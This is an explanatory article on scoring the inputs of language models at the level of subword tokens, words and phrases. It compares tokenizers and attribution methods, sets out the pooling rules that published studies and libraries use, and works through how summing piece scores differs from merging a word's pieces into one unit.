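# Subword, word and phrase units for token attribution in language models

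## What is a token attribution score, and why do tokens not match words?

An attribution score is a number that measures how much one part of a model's input contributed to a chosen output, called the target. The target might be the score of a class such as "negative review", or the log-probability of a particular continuation. Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a few bytes. Attribution methods usually give each token one score, and software shows the scores as colours over the text so that a user can look for the parts of a prompt that led the model to its answer.

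People, however, read words and phrases. A tutorial for Captum, a library of attribution methods for the PyTorch framework, uses an unfinished prompt about a lawyer named Dave who "lives in Palm Coast, FL", which the model has to continue with his hobbies. The prompt has fourteen words when split at spaces, but Llama 2, the Meta model in the tutorial, receives eighteen tokens. The extra tokens come from punctuation and split words. The tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens, can break "Palm" into "_Pal" and "m", where the underscore stands for the space before the word. Each of these tokens is a piece, meaning a token that is only part of a word. The explanation then gives each piece its own score, although a reader couldn't connect either one with Florida.

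### How a tokenizer cuts text

A vocabulary of whole words can never be complete, because new names, compounds and misspellings keep appearing. Single characters cover everything but make sequences very long, so subword tokenizers compromise between the two. The best-known method is byte-pair encoding, a 1994 compression algorithm that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted to text in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, still describe byte-pair encoding as the de facto standard.

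Training begins with a list of words and their frequencies. The algorithm splits each word into characters and adds an end-of-word mark. It then counts all pairs of neighbouring symbols within each word and merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol. It repeats the counting and merging for a preset number of merges. Frequent words end up as single symbols, while rare words stay split into several.

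Sennrich and colleagues give a toy dictionary of "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". With a dot marking the end of a word, the first four merges are r + · → r·, l + o → lo, lo + w → low, and e + r· → er·. The tokenizer cuts a new word by splitting it into characters and replaying the merges in the same order. It cuts "lower", which is not in the dictionary, into "low" and "er·".

Two other methods are common. WordPiece, the tokenizer of Google's 2018 model BERT, chooses its merges by the likelihood of the training text instead of by frequency. It cuts a word by repeatedly taking the longest vocabulary entry that fits. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (2020) gives the example of "johanson", which may become "johan" and "##son". Unigram, which Kudo (2018) introduced in *Subword Regularization*, starts with a vocabulary that is far too large and prunes it. It gives every possible segmentation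 of a text (every way of cutting it into tokens) a probability equal to the product of its tokens' probabilities. The segmentation that a model's tokenizer actually produces is called the canonical segmentation.

The cut in "low" + "er" happens to fall where a linguist would put it. Nothing in the procedure guarantees this, since it only counts, and Alqahtani and colleagues observe that token boundaries often mirror statistical artifacts rather than linguistic structure. They also cite evidence that more than 90% of common words are single tokens. So the mismatch is no problem for most of an ordinary English sentence. It gathers in names, technical terms and rare forms, which are often the words that a user most wants explained. (A different tokenizer would cut them differently, with effects on the explanation that a later section takes up.)

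### Matching tokens back to words

Most tokenizers add a mark that helps to reassemble words. BERT puts "##" before a piece that continues a word. SentencePiece (Kudo and Richardson, 2018) treats the space as an ordinary symbol and writes it as an underscore, so "Hello world." can become "Hello", "_wor", "ld" and ".", with each underscore marking the start of a new word. GPT-2 does much the same with "Ġ".

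Character offsets, which record where in the original text each token came from, are a more general aid than marks. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* calls this record the offset mapping. Offsets still work when marks fail, for example when the tokenizer has replaced an unknown character with a placeholder. They also help when the tokenizer has normalized the text first. SentencePiece, for instance, converts the full-width Latin letters found in Japanese text into plain ones by default.

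Offsets locate a token in the text, but in Hugging Face's software the pre-tokenizer determines what counts as a word. According to Hugging Face's *Tokenizers documentation*, it splits the text into word-level chunks before the subword algorithm runs. A reply in the company's forum thread *What is a "word"?* says the definition depends on the tokenizer. Some tokenizers split at spaces, some at spaces and punctuation, and some by more complex rules.

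Punctuation is a common source of mismatch between tokens and words. In the SentencePiece example, the full stop has no underscore, so a program that starts a new word only at underscores will count it as part of "world" and include its score in the word's score. A pre-tokenizer that splits at punctuation would keep the two apart, but it would also cut "y'all" into "y", an apostrophe and "all". Hyphens and slashes cause similar problems. The gene name "HER-2/neu", which Alqahtani and colleagues mention, is one word when split at spaces and five items when split at spaces and punctuation. Whether a number is split depends on a tokenizer setting. The tokenizer in *Training and Evaluation of a Multilingual Tokenizer for GPT-SW3* (2023) splits numbers into digits, so "2026" has four digit tokens, though few readers would want a separate score for each digit.

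Outside the Latin alphabet, a token can be smaller than a character. Many tokenizers operate on bytes in the standard encoding UTF-8, which uses three bytes for each character in Chinese, Thai and Devanagari, the script of Hindi (*Universal Byte-Level Encoding*, 2026). *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) points out that byte-level vocabularies allow tokens that begin or end in the middle of a character. *BPE Stays on SCRIPT* (2025) reports a byte-based tokenizer for Thai in which 42,831 tokens mixed whole and partial characters. Such a token has no printable form, and two neighbouring tokens may map to the same character.

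Chinese, Japanese and Thai are written without spaces between words, so the underscore that SentencePiece uses to represent a space doesn't mark word boundaries. A separate word segmenter has to supply them. Kudo and Richardson, who introduced SentencePiece, ran one on Japanese output before scoring its translation quality. Because SentencePiece can learn its tokens from raw sentences, a segmenter's boundary may fall inside a token, and there is no basis for dividing that token's score between the two words. Anyone who reports word scores should state how they defined a word.

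### Four kinds of score

Four scores recur below. A text has $n$ tokens, and token $i$ enters the network as an embedding $x_i$, a list of $d$ numbers. The value of the target on the text is $f(x)$, and the baseline $\tilde{x}$ is an input that represents the absence of the tokens.

**Gradient times input** starts from the gradient, which measures how fast the target changes when an embedding changes slightly. Speed of change alone is not contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a future capital of $1.05\,a + 10\,b$ from two investments $a$ and $b$. A dollar in $b$ brings far more, but if $a$ is \$100,000 and $b$ is \$1,000, then $a$ contributes \$105,000 and $b$ only \$10,000. Hence the multiplication:

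$$\mathrm{GI}_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x)\cdot x_i = \sum_{k=1}^{d} x_{ik}\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_{ik}}$$

This score is the amount the target would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero and the slope stayed as it is at the input. The score is itself a sum over the $d$ numbers in the embedding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes such aggregation as the general practice, because people can't interpret scores for single embedding dimensions.

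**Integrated gradients** exist because slopes do not stay as they are. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, take a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so gradient times input gives a score of zero, although the output has plainly moved from its baseline value. Their method averages the slope over the whole straight path from baseline to input:

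$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i-\tilde{x}_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(\tilde{x}+\alpha(x-\tilde{x})\big)\,d\alpha$$

It is the average slope on the way from the baseline, times the distance travelled. In the example, the average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, which gives the right answer, 1. In practice, a computer approximates the integral by adding up gradients at a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. For text, they recommend the all-zero embedding as the baseline but acknowledge that it doesn't correspond to any valid input.

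**Leave-one-out** needs no gradients. It runs the model a second time without token $i$:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

A token's attribution score measures how much less likely the target becomes when that token alone is deleted or replaced. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied a version of this to the words of film reviews, dividing the change in log-likelihood by its original value. Some words scored below zero. For example, one unfavorable review called a film "flat, but with a revelatory performance", and erasing "revelatory" made the classifier more confident of the correct label. Captum deletes tokens by default, but its tutorial also replaces "Palm Coast" with "Seattle", on the grounds that a prompt with text missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

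**The Shapley value** comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. Here the tokens are the players. Let $N$ be the set of all tokens and $v(S)$ the target's value when only the tokens in $S$ are present and the others are at their baseline. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several earlier attribution methods together under this formula:

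$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The Shapley value of token $i$ is the average change in the target when that token is added to the text, taken over all orders in which the tokens could be added. An exact calculation for the eighteen tokens of the "Palm Coast" prompt needs $2^{18}$, or 262,144, versions of the prompt, so most software estimates the value from a sample.

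### Completeness

A score satisfies completeness if the scores of all tokens add up to $f(x)-f(\tilde{x})$, the target's value on the text minus its value on the baseline. Integrated gradients satisfy completeness exactly when the integral is exact, and approximately when it is computed as a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check the total and add steps if it is off. The Shapley value also satisfies completeness. If tokens are added one at a time to the empty text, in any order, the changes in the target's value add up to its value on the full text minus its value on the empty text, and averaging over orders keeps that total. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy.

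Gradient times input and leave-one-out do not satisfy completeness in general. In an example from the Captum tutorial, a model predicts golf as a hobby if a person is a lawyer *or* lives in Palm Coast. Let the target be 1 when the model predicts golf and 0 otherwise. If both facts are in the input, removing either one alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 0, although together they account for the whole prediction. The Shapley value gives each ½. If the model required both facts, leave-one-out would give each a score of 1, for a sum of 2, although their total effect is 1.

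Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, and they call a preference between methods here somewhat subjective. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign the whole change in output to the first input, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. Completeness also applies only to the whole input. Ancona and colleagues proved that scores from gradient times input, integrated gradients and leave-one-out add up to the effect of removing each possible group of inputs only if the model behaves linearly, in which case all three methods give the same scores. In a real language model, the scores of "_Pal" and "m" therefore need not add up to the effect of removing "Palm".

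### From tokens to larger units

A user can pool the two scores for "Palm", which means computing the token scores as usual and then combining them, for example by adding or averaging. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) suggests averaging the scores for "Himalayas", which the tokenizer splits into "Himal" and "ayas".

They also raise the alternative of merging the pieces into one unit before attribution starts, so that they are always present or absent together. For the Shapley value, this means that all tokens of a word count as a single player. Merging also reduces the computation. Captum lets users mark their own segments in a template, and its tutorial groups name with pronoun and city with state, which leaves three players and only eight combinations to try.

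Scores for whole words are not always enough. "Palm Coast" names a city, but neither word does so alone, so a reader may want a score for the phrase. They may also want a separate score for the interaction, which is the difference between the words' joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. Methods of this third kind score spans, which are runs of adjacent tokens, and some arrange the spans in a tree from single words up to the full sentence.

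## Should the scores of a word's pieces be summed, averaged or reduced to the largest?

The pooling rule can change which of two words ranks higher. Suppose one word has three pieces that each score 0.2, and another word is a single token that scores 0.4. Summing ranks the three-piece word higher, at 0.6 to 0.4, while averaging ranks it lower, at 0.2 to 0.4.

### The rules

The table applies the common rules to three sets of piece scores.

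| Rule | Word score | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | +0.5, −0.4 | 0.3, −0.7, 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | all piece scores added | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Mean | sum divided by the number of pieces | 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.1 |
| Maximum | highest score | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Signed absolute maximum | score furthest from zero, with its sign | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| Positive sum | scores above zero added, the rest ignored | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
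| First piece | score of the first piece | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Last piece | score of the last piece | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

For the last set of scores, the rules don't even agree on whether the word counts for or against the target.

### Completeness

The sum is the only one of these rules that preserves completeness in general. Every token belongs to exactly one word, so adding within words and then across words is the same as adding all the tokens:

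$$\sum_{\text{words } w}\;\sum_{j\in w} s_j=\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i = f(x)-f(\tilde{x})$$

The usual argument for the sum is that it preserves completeness. Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, use a language model's internal states to predict brain scans of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*, then ask which words the prediction depends on. They sum each word's token scores, call this standard practice, and note that it suits integrated gradients for this reason. Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, gives much the same reason for summing Shapley values from two classifiers that label news sentences as biased or unbiased.

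Using the mean as a word's score changes the total. In the opening example, the token scores of the two words add up to 1.0, but their averaged word scores add up to only 0.6. The missing 0.4 was part of the three-piece word's contribution. Amara and colleagues, whose proposal came up in the previous section, speak of assigning the average importance to the tokens of a word. If "Himal" and "ayas" each receive the average of their two scores, the total over tokens stays the same. It shrinks only when the average becomes the score of the whole word.

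Suppose that "Himal" and "ayas" raise the target by 0.6 together and by nothing separately. The Shapley value gives each piece 0.3. Their sum is 0.6, which matches the effect of the whole word, while their mean is 0.3. If the tokenizer had split the word into three pieces that raised the target by 0.6 only when all three were present, the mean would be 0.2. So for scores that satisfy completeness, averaging gives a word a lower score when it is split into more pieces, even if its effect is the same.

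None of this helps when the token scores lack completeness. Leave-one-out, for example, gives "Himal" and "ayas" 0.6 each, which is also their joint effect, so the sum is too large by a factor of two and the mean is right only by coincidence.

### Opposite signs

If a word's two pieces score +0.5 and −0.4, their sum is +0.1, the same score as a one-token word that hardly matters. The sum is correct as the word's net contribution, but it hides the two larger scores. The maximum is +0.5, which leaves out the −0.4.

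The maximum can also mislead. If a tokenizer cuts "unhappy" into "un" and "happy", the scores for the class "positive review" might be −0.6 for "un" and +0.5 for "happy". Under the maximum, "unhappy" then appears as strong evidence for a positive review. The positive sum has the same fault. The sum gives −0.1 and the signed absolute maximum gives −0.6, so both at least have the right sign.

A small change in the pieces' scores can reverse the sign of the signed absolute maximum. For scores of +0.50 and −0.49, it is +0.50. If a slightly different baseline changes the scores to +0.49 and −0.50, it becomes −0.50, and the word's colour changes from strongly for to strongly against. The sum changes only from 0.01 to −0.01.

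Sometimes the user wants to see a single piece. *DePass* (2025) presents a method that splits a model's computation into contributions from its inputs, with raw scores that add up exactly to the target's logit (the model's output for a token before conversion to a probability). Scores may disperse over the pieces of a name, but according to *DePass* a high score on one piece can point to the trigger for the model's memory of the whole name. The maximum would preserve the size of that score, which the sum would obscure, but neither would identify the piece. An easy solution is to show the piece scores next to the word score.

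### Words of different length

Taking the mean makes long and short words comparable only on average. Suppose the token scores are pure noise, each drawn independently and uniformly from the range between 0 and 1. A one-token word then scores above 0.9 in 10% of cases. A three-token word does so in about 88% of cases under the sum, 27% under the maximum and 0.5% under the mean.

The sum and the maximum therefore favour words with many pieces, the sum far more strongly. The mean pulls the scores of these words towards the middle, so one-token words fill both the top and the bottom of the ranking. A user who looks only at the five highest-scoring words will then rarely see a name with several pieces, even if its typical score is as high as any other word's.

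The first-piece and last-piece rules avoid the problem because they use exactly one token score per word. However, they ignore the remaining pieces, so a name such as "Himal" + "ayas" could get a high or a low score depending on which piece the attribution method gave the higher score.

The bias of the sum is limited when the scores satisfy completeness, because the effect of the whole text fixes their total and extra pieces can't raise it. Negative scores also limit the bias by offsetting positive ones. Neither limit applies when the scores are never negative.

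### Scores without a sign

Gradient methods need an earlier round of pooling, over the embedding dimensions, to get one score per token. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares the mean over dimensions with the $L_2$ norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. Unlike the mean over a word's pieces, the mean over dimensions keeps the ranking that a sum would give, because it divides every token's sum by the same number $d$. The norm can change the ranking because it is never negative. It measures how strongly the target reacts to a token, but not in which direction.

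Summing norms within a word favours words with many pieces, since each extra piece can only add to the score. Four pieces that each have a background level of 0.1 sum to 0.4, the same score as a single token with a real effect of that size.

Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025), in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, compute how much each of ten context words matters to a model's next-word prediction, and use the scores to predict brain scans of people listening to stories. They take the $L_1$ norm (the sum of absolute values) of each token's gradient, or the $L_2$ norm of its gradient times input, and then add up the norms of each word's tokens. These two methods matched brain activity better than integrated gradients and erasure did. But a summed norm also reflects how many pieces a word has, and words with many pieces tend to be rare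 and long. Rarity and length may well affect a listener's brain activity too. The paper's acoustic control covers the sound spectrum, loudness and word rate, but not the number of pieces. Repeating the analysis with averaged norms would be an easy way to check whether the number of pieces affects the result.

With norms, the order of the two rounds of pooling matters as well. The paper that introduced Inseq, a library for attributing generated text, describes one order: *Inseq* (2023) takes the word "Explanation", cut into "Expl" and "anation", and suggests merging the scores of the pieces first and the embedding dimensions afterwards. For an example with only two dimensions, let the pieces have the score vectors (0.5, −0.1) and (−0.4, 0.3):

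- Adding the vectors gives (0.1, 0.2), with a norm of 0.22.
- Taking the norms first gives 0.51 and 0.50. Their maximum is 0.51 and their sum is 1.01.
- Taking the value furthest from zero in each dimension gives (0.5, 0.3), with a norm of 0.58. This vector belongs to neither piece.

The results range from 0.22 to 1.01 for the same gradients. If the user sums in both rounds, the result is 0.3 in either order.

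### What published studies do

Chiang and Lee (2022) use the maximum in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*. They asked crowd workers to mark the important words in film reviews and commonsense questions, and compared the answers with five attribution methods applied to BERT. If a word has pieces A and B, its score is $\max(s_A, s_B)$. They treat all scores as positive, which fits the norms they use for the gradient methods but fits occlusion, their version of leave-one-out, less well because its scores can be negative. This probably makes little difference, because they keep only the top $k$ words of each text, where $k$ is the average number of words the workers marked. Summing the norms would have put more words with many pieces in the top $k$.

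Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, use the positive sum, which adds only the scores above zero, though they pool tokens into passages of context rather than words. They divide each passage's sum by the total over all passages and check whether the passage has more than an equal share. The token scores come from TokenShapley, which computes Shapley values from the model's hidden states.

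A share of a total makes little sense when some parts are negative, which is a good reason to set negative scores to zero. But the result depends on whether this clipping happens before or after the token scores are summed. If a passage has twenty tokens whose scores alternate between +0.1 and −0.1, the signed sum is 0, but clipping each token first gives 1.0. A long passage can therefore get a large share from noise alone. Trinh and colleagues clip later for another method, AttriBoT, which scores each passage as a whole and so has no token scores to pool.

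| Source | Token scores | Pooling rule | Larger unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ghosh | Shapley values | sum | word |
| Proietti and colleagues | mainly integrated gradients | sum | word |
| Rahimi and colleagues | mainly norms of gradients | sum | word |
| Amara and colleagues | any (proposal) | mean | word |
| Chiang and Lee | norms, occlusion and others | maximum | word |
| Trinh and colleagues | Shapley values from hidden states | positive sum | passage |
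| Inseq | any (library default) | signed absolute maximum | word or other span |

*The Unheard Alternative* (2025), a study of speech-to-text models, lists averaging and taking the maximum as earlier practices in text generation and calls both simplistic. Summing is common but far from universal, so two papers that both report "word importance" may have computed different quantities.

### Library defaults

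Inseq (2023) offers seven functions for pooling scores: mean, maximum, minimum, sum, product, signed absolute maximum and vector norm. Unless the user chooses another, it uses the signed absolute maximum for words and other spans. In an example from the documentation in Inseq's source code, the scores 0.3, −0.7 and 0.1 become −0.7.

In practice, scores have often lost their sign before this rule is applied. According to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of inseq*, since version 0.3.3 the library has reduced gradient scores to their $L_2$ norm and then rescaled them so that the scores at each generation step add up to one. The results are always positive, even for integrated gradients, so the signed absolute maximum is simply the maximum. The developers say they made the change because a 2022 study by Bastings and colleagues had found the norm faithful in transformer models,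 and because positive shares are easier to understand. But the rescaled scores no longer add up to a change in the target, so switching the word rule to the sum gives shares of 100% but does not restore completeness in the original sense.

These defaults may change. Gitpedia's *Inseq* page lists a version 0.7.0 from February 2026 with "New Aggregators" among its headline features, so anyone relying on a default should check it in the installed version.

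Interpreto, a newer library for Hugging Face models, lets users set the unit for every attribution method to all tokens, tokens, words or sentences, according to its *API*. Gradient methods also have a setting for the pooling rule because they first produce scores for tokens, as Interpreto's *attribution walkthrough* explains. Methods that delete or replace parts of the text don't need this setting, as they can treat a whole word as one unit from the start. The documentation is inconsistent about the default unit, with the walkthrough giving all tokens and Interpreto's *integrated gradients* page giving words. Setting both the unit and the pooling rule explicitly avoids relying on the defaults.

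### Punctuation and special tokens

Pooling also requires deciding which tokens belong to the word. If "world" scores 0.6 and the comma after it counts as part of the word, a comma score of 0 leaves the sum and the maximum at 0.6 but lowers the mean to 0.3. If the comma scores 0.7, the maximum assigns the comma's score to the word.

Inseq groups pieces by their boundary marks, so a comma joins the word before it. The default mark is the SentencePiece underscore, and a GPT-2 user has to supply "Ġ" instead. Otherwise, the code finds no marks, logs a warning and leaves the pieces unpooled. Ghosh combines the marks with the original text and adds steps to correct the effects of punctuation and fragments.

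Special tokens, such as markers for the beginning and end of a sequence, can receive scores even though they correspond to nothing the user wrote. According to Ecosyste.ms, Inseq has since version 0.6.0 always included the beginning marker, if there is one, when it attributes output to earlier tokens in the same sequence. If the scores add up to one and the marker receives 0.4, only 0.6 is left for all the words. Hiding the marker and rescaling the other scores would make each word look more influential than it was.

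Before version 0.7.0, Inseq's grouping code could also merge the beginning marker with the first word of a text, because it started a new word only at a token with a boundary mark. In GPT-2's tokenization, the first word has no such mark because no space precedes it. Under the default rule, the word then took on the marker's score if that score was larger.

In integrated gradients, special tokens score exactly zero if the baseline contains the same special tokens as the input, because $x_i-\tilde{x}_i=0$ for each of them. For the Shapley value, the user can keep special tokens in every version of the text, so that they aren't players. In both cases the scores of the words and punctuation marks alone add up to the full change in the target. Otherwise, a separate entry for "special tokens" accounts for the rest of the change.

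### Words in the output

If the word the model produces also has several pieces, the target must be pooled across them. The probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so Inseq multiplies probabilities and adds cross-entropies (negative log-probabilities). In a next-word comparison, Proietti and colleagues instead average the cross-entropy over the next word's pieces. Compared with adding, averaging over three pieces divides every integrated-gradients score by three. This doesn't change the ranking of input words for that target, but it does change comparisons between targets of different lengths.

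Multiplying the pieces' probabilities can overstate the probability of a word, because the pieces may be only the beginning of a longer word. Italian "professore" (a male professor) is also the start of "professoressa" (a female professor), so the probability of its pieces includes cases in which the model goes on to write "professoressa". *The Unheard Alternative* avoids this with a method by Pimentel and Meister (2024), which accounts for whether a new word or a punctuation mark follows. The correction matters a great deal because the study is about why a model chose one grammatical gender over the other.

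### Limits of any pooling rule

Choosing a good pooling rule can't make unreliable token scores reliable. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) pooled fine-grained scores into word scores, which was expected to cancel out small variations. Agreement between the resulting explanations still never rose above 0.6 on the word-based tasks. It was much higher for methods that needed no pooling because they removed whole words.

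## Is a word's summed score the same as its score when treated as one unit?

With integrated gradients, summing the scores of a word's pieces gives the same result as merging the pieces before attribution. With leave-one-out and the Shapley value, the two results often differ, which can change which word ranks first. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) made a similar comparison for sentences, between direct scores and scores pooled from tokens.

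### Integrated gradients

Suppose a word $w$ has $k$ pieces, each with an embedding of $d$ numbers. Merging the pieces gives one unit with a vector $x_w$ of $kd$ numbers. To score this unit, integrated gradients multiply each number's distance from the baseline by its average slope along the path, then add up the $kd$ products. The piece scores contain exactly the same products in $k$ batches:

$$\mathrm{IG}_w=(x_w-\tilde{x}_w)\cdot\int_0^1\nabla_{x_w}f\,d\alpha=\sum_{j\in w}(x_j-\tilde{x}_j)\cdot\int_0^1\nabla_{x_j}f\,d\alpha=\sum_{j\in w}\mathrm{IG}_j$$

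Here all gradients come from points on the straight path between baseline and input. The two scores are still equal when a computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps, as long as both calculations use the same steps. Gradient times input has the same property, because it is also a sum of products.

For the two scores to match, both calculations must use the same segmentation, baseline and straight path. The scores can differ if one calculation starts from mask tokens and the other from all-zero embeddings. They can also differ when score vectors are reduced to norms. If two pieces have score vectors with $L_2$ norms of 3 and 4, the norms sum to 7, but concatenating the vectors gives one vector with a norm of 5.

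Even though the two scores are equal, a word's score can still depend on how many pieces it has. Take a toy model in which each token is a single number, 0 at the baseline and 1 in the input, and the target is the product of the numbers for the word's $k$ pieces and one other word. On the straight path all the numbers equal $\alpha$, so the slope for each token is $\alpha^k$, which averages $1/(k+1)$. The word therefore scores $k/(k+1)$ whether its pieces' scores are summed or it is treated as one unit. That is 1/2 for one piece and 3/4 for three.

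### Leave-one-out

With leave-one-out, by contrast, the scores of a word's pieces may not sum to the word's score. Suppose that deleting a three-piece word lowers the target by $E$. If the model needs every piece to recognise the word, deleting any one piece also lowers the target by $E$, so the piece scores sum to $3E$. If any one piece is enough, deleting a single piece changes nothing, so the piece scores sum to zero, even though deleting the whole word still lowers the target by $E$.

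For a word with two pieces $a$ and $b$, the error of the sum is

$$\mathrm{LOO}_a+\mathrm{LOO}_b-\mathrm{LOO}_{ab}=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus a})-f(x_{\setminus b})+f(x_{\setminus ab})$$

Deleting $a$ may leave a different word in the text. For example, "unhappy" can be cut into "un" and "happy", with the score for "positive review" as the target. Suppose the target is −2 with the whole word, +2 with only "happy", −0.5 with only "un", and 0 with neither. Leave-one-out gives "un" a score of −4, because it compares "unhappy" with "happy", and it gives "happy" −1.5. These scores sum to −5.5, while deleting the whole word at once gives it a score of −2.

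No pooling rule can recover the whole word's score from the scores of its pieces, since those scores contain no information about the text without the whole word. Their mean is right if every piece is necessary, but it is zero if any one piece is sufficient. Running the model once without the word provides the missing information. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2025) does this for units of any size.

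### The Shapley value

Suppose a model predicts golf as a hobby only if the prompt contains both "Palm" and "Coast". As before, the target is 1 if the model predicts golf and 0 otherwise. "Coast" is a single token, but the tokenizer splits "Palm" into $k$ tokens, all of which must be present for the model to predict golf.

If we add the tokens to the text one at a time in random order, the target changes from 0 to 1 when we add the last of these $k+1$ tokens. Each is equally likely to be last, so each has a Shapley value of $1/(k+1)$. The values for the $k$ pieces of "Palm" sum to $k/(k+1)$. If we treat "Palm" as a single unit, it comes last in half of the orders, so its value is $1/2$.

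When the tokenizer splits "Palm" into "_Pal" and "m", summing their scores gives "Palm" 2/3 and "Coast" 1/3. The model's output depends equally on both words, but the split makes "Palm" look twice as important. Treating the two pieces as one unit gives each word 1/2. This also changes the score of "Coast", which was already a single token.

The sum can also be too low. *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a master's thesis (Fulop, 2024), gives an example with three features, two of which are interchangeable. In the golf case, the equivalent is a model that needs "Coast" and at least one piece of "Palm". "_Pal" makes a difference only if it is added after "Coast" and before "m", which happens in one of the six orders. Each piece of "Palm" gets 1/6 and "Coast" gets 2/3, so the summed score of "Palm" is 1/3, while the merged word again gets 1/2.

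### Dividends

A general rule for when the two scores agree requires splitting the target into effects that belong to particular sets of tokens. Game theorists call these effects Harsanyi dividends. Measure the target from its baseline value, so that $v(\emptyset)=0$. The dividend $m(S)$ is what remains of $v(S)$ after subtracting the dividends of all smaller sets inside $S$:

$$m(S)=v(S)-\sum_{T\subsetneq S}m(T)$$

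A single token's dividend is the effect of that token alone. In the "unhappy" example, "un" has a dividend of −0.5 and "happy" has one of +2. Together they produce −2, so the pair's dividend, the effect that neither piece has by itself, is −2 + 0.5 − 2 = −3.5. The dividends of all sets of tokens in a text add up to the target's value on the full text.

The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the tokens in its set:

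$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{m(S)}{|S|}$$

So "un" gets −0.5 − 1.75 = −2.25 and "happy" gets 2 − 1.75 = 0.25, if no other word interacts with them. Their sum is −2, the effect of the whole word.

Now take a set $S$ with $p$ tokens inside a word and $q$ tokens outside it, where $p$ is at least 1. Under summing, the word receives $p$ of the $p+q$ equal shares, which is $m(S)\,p/(p+q)$. Merging turns the $p$ tokens into one player, so $q+1$ players divide the dividend and the word receives $m(S)/(q+1)$. The difference is

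$$m(S)\left[\frac{p}{p+q}-\frac{1}{q+1}\right]=m(S)\,\frac{q\,(p-1)}{(p+q)(q+1)}$$

which is zero only if $p=1$ or $q=0$ (or there is no dividend to divide). Summing and merging therefore agree on effects that involve only one token of the word, and on effects that stay inside the word. They disagree when at least two pieces combine with something outside. In the original golf example, a single dividend of 1 belongs to all $k+1$ tokens, with $p=k$ and $q=1$. Where the pieces are interchangeable, each piece has a dividend of 1 together with "Coast", and all three tokens have a dividend of −1. Summing gives ½ + ½ − ⅔ = ⅓, and merging gives ½ + ½ − ½ = ½.

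The ratio of the summed share to the merged share is $p(q+1)/(p+q)$, which approaches $p$ as the number of outside tokens, $q$, grows. When an effect involves a three-piece word and many outside tokens, the word's summed share is almost three times its merged share. This probably matters for language models, because the meaning of a name or a rare term often depends on many words around it.

The formula assumes that only one word is merged. If all words are units, the word's share is one divided by the number of words that $S$ touches. For example, if a dividend belongs to all the tokens of two words with two pieces each, summing and merging both give each word half. The distortion comes from unequal splitting. Compared with merging, summing gives a larger share to words with more pieces than the average in $S$ and a smaller share to words with fewer.

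Dividends also explain the errors of leave-one-out. Deleting a token removes the dividend of every set that contains it, so the token's leave-one-out score is the sum of those dividends, each counted in full. If a set contains $p$ tokens from the word, its dividend enters the summed score $p$ times and the merged score once, however many tokens from outside the word the set contains, so the two scores count it equally only if $p=1$.

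### Group values in game theory

Game theorists face the same choice when they score a group of players. *The Shapley Group Value* (Flores, Molina and Tejada, 2018) gives the example of police who want to pick out a small group in a terrorist network. The $k$ most valuable individuals may not form the most valuable group of $k$. The paper defines a group's value by merging the group into one player and computing that player's Shapley value.

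Flores and colleagues' central case generalises the golf example to a result that requires all $n$ players. A group of $c$ players gets $1/(n-c+1)$ under merging and $c/n$ under summing. They prove that the two approaches need to differ only in this assumption. Merging follows from the value $1/(n-c+1)$ and three other axioms, and replacing that value with $c/n$ while keeping the other three gives the sum of Shapley values.

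So anyone choosing between the two has to decide how much credit a group should get when every member of every group is indispensable. Flores and colleagues compare this to a vote in which a bill needs every party's support, and each party has equal power however many seats it holds. The comparison suits words well, because the number of pieces in "Palm" comes from merge counts in the tokenizer's training text, which is no reason to give the word more of the credit.

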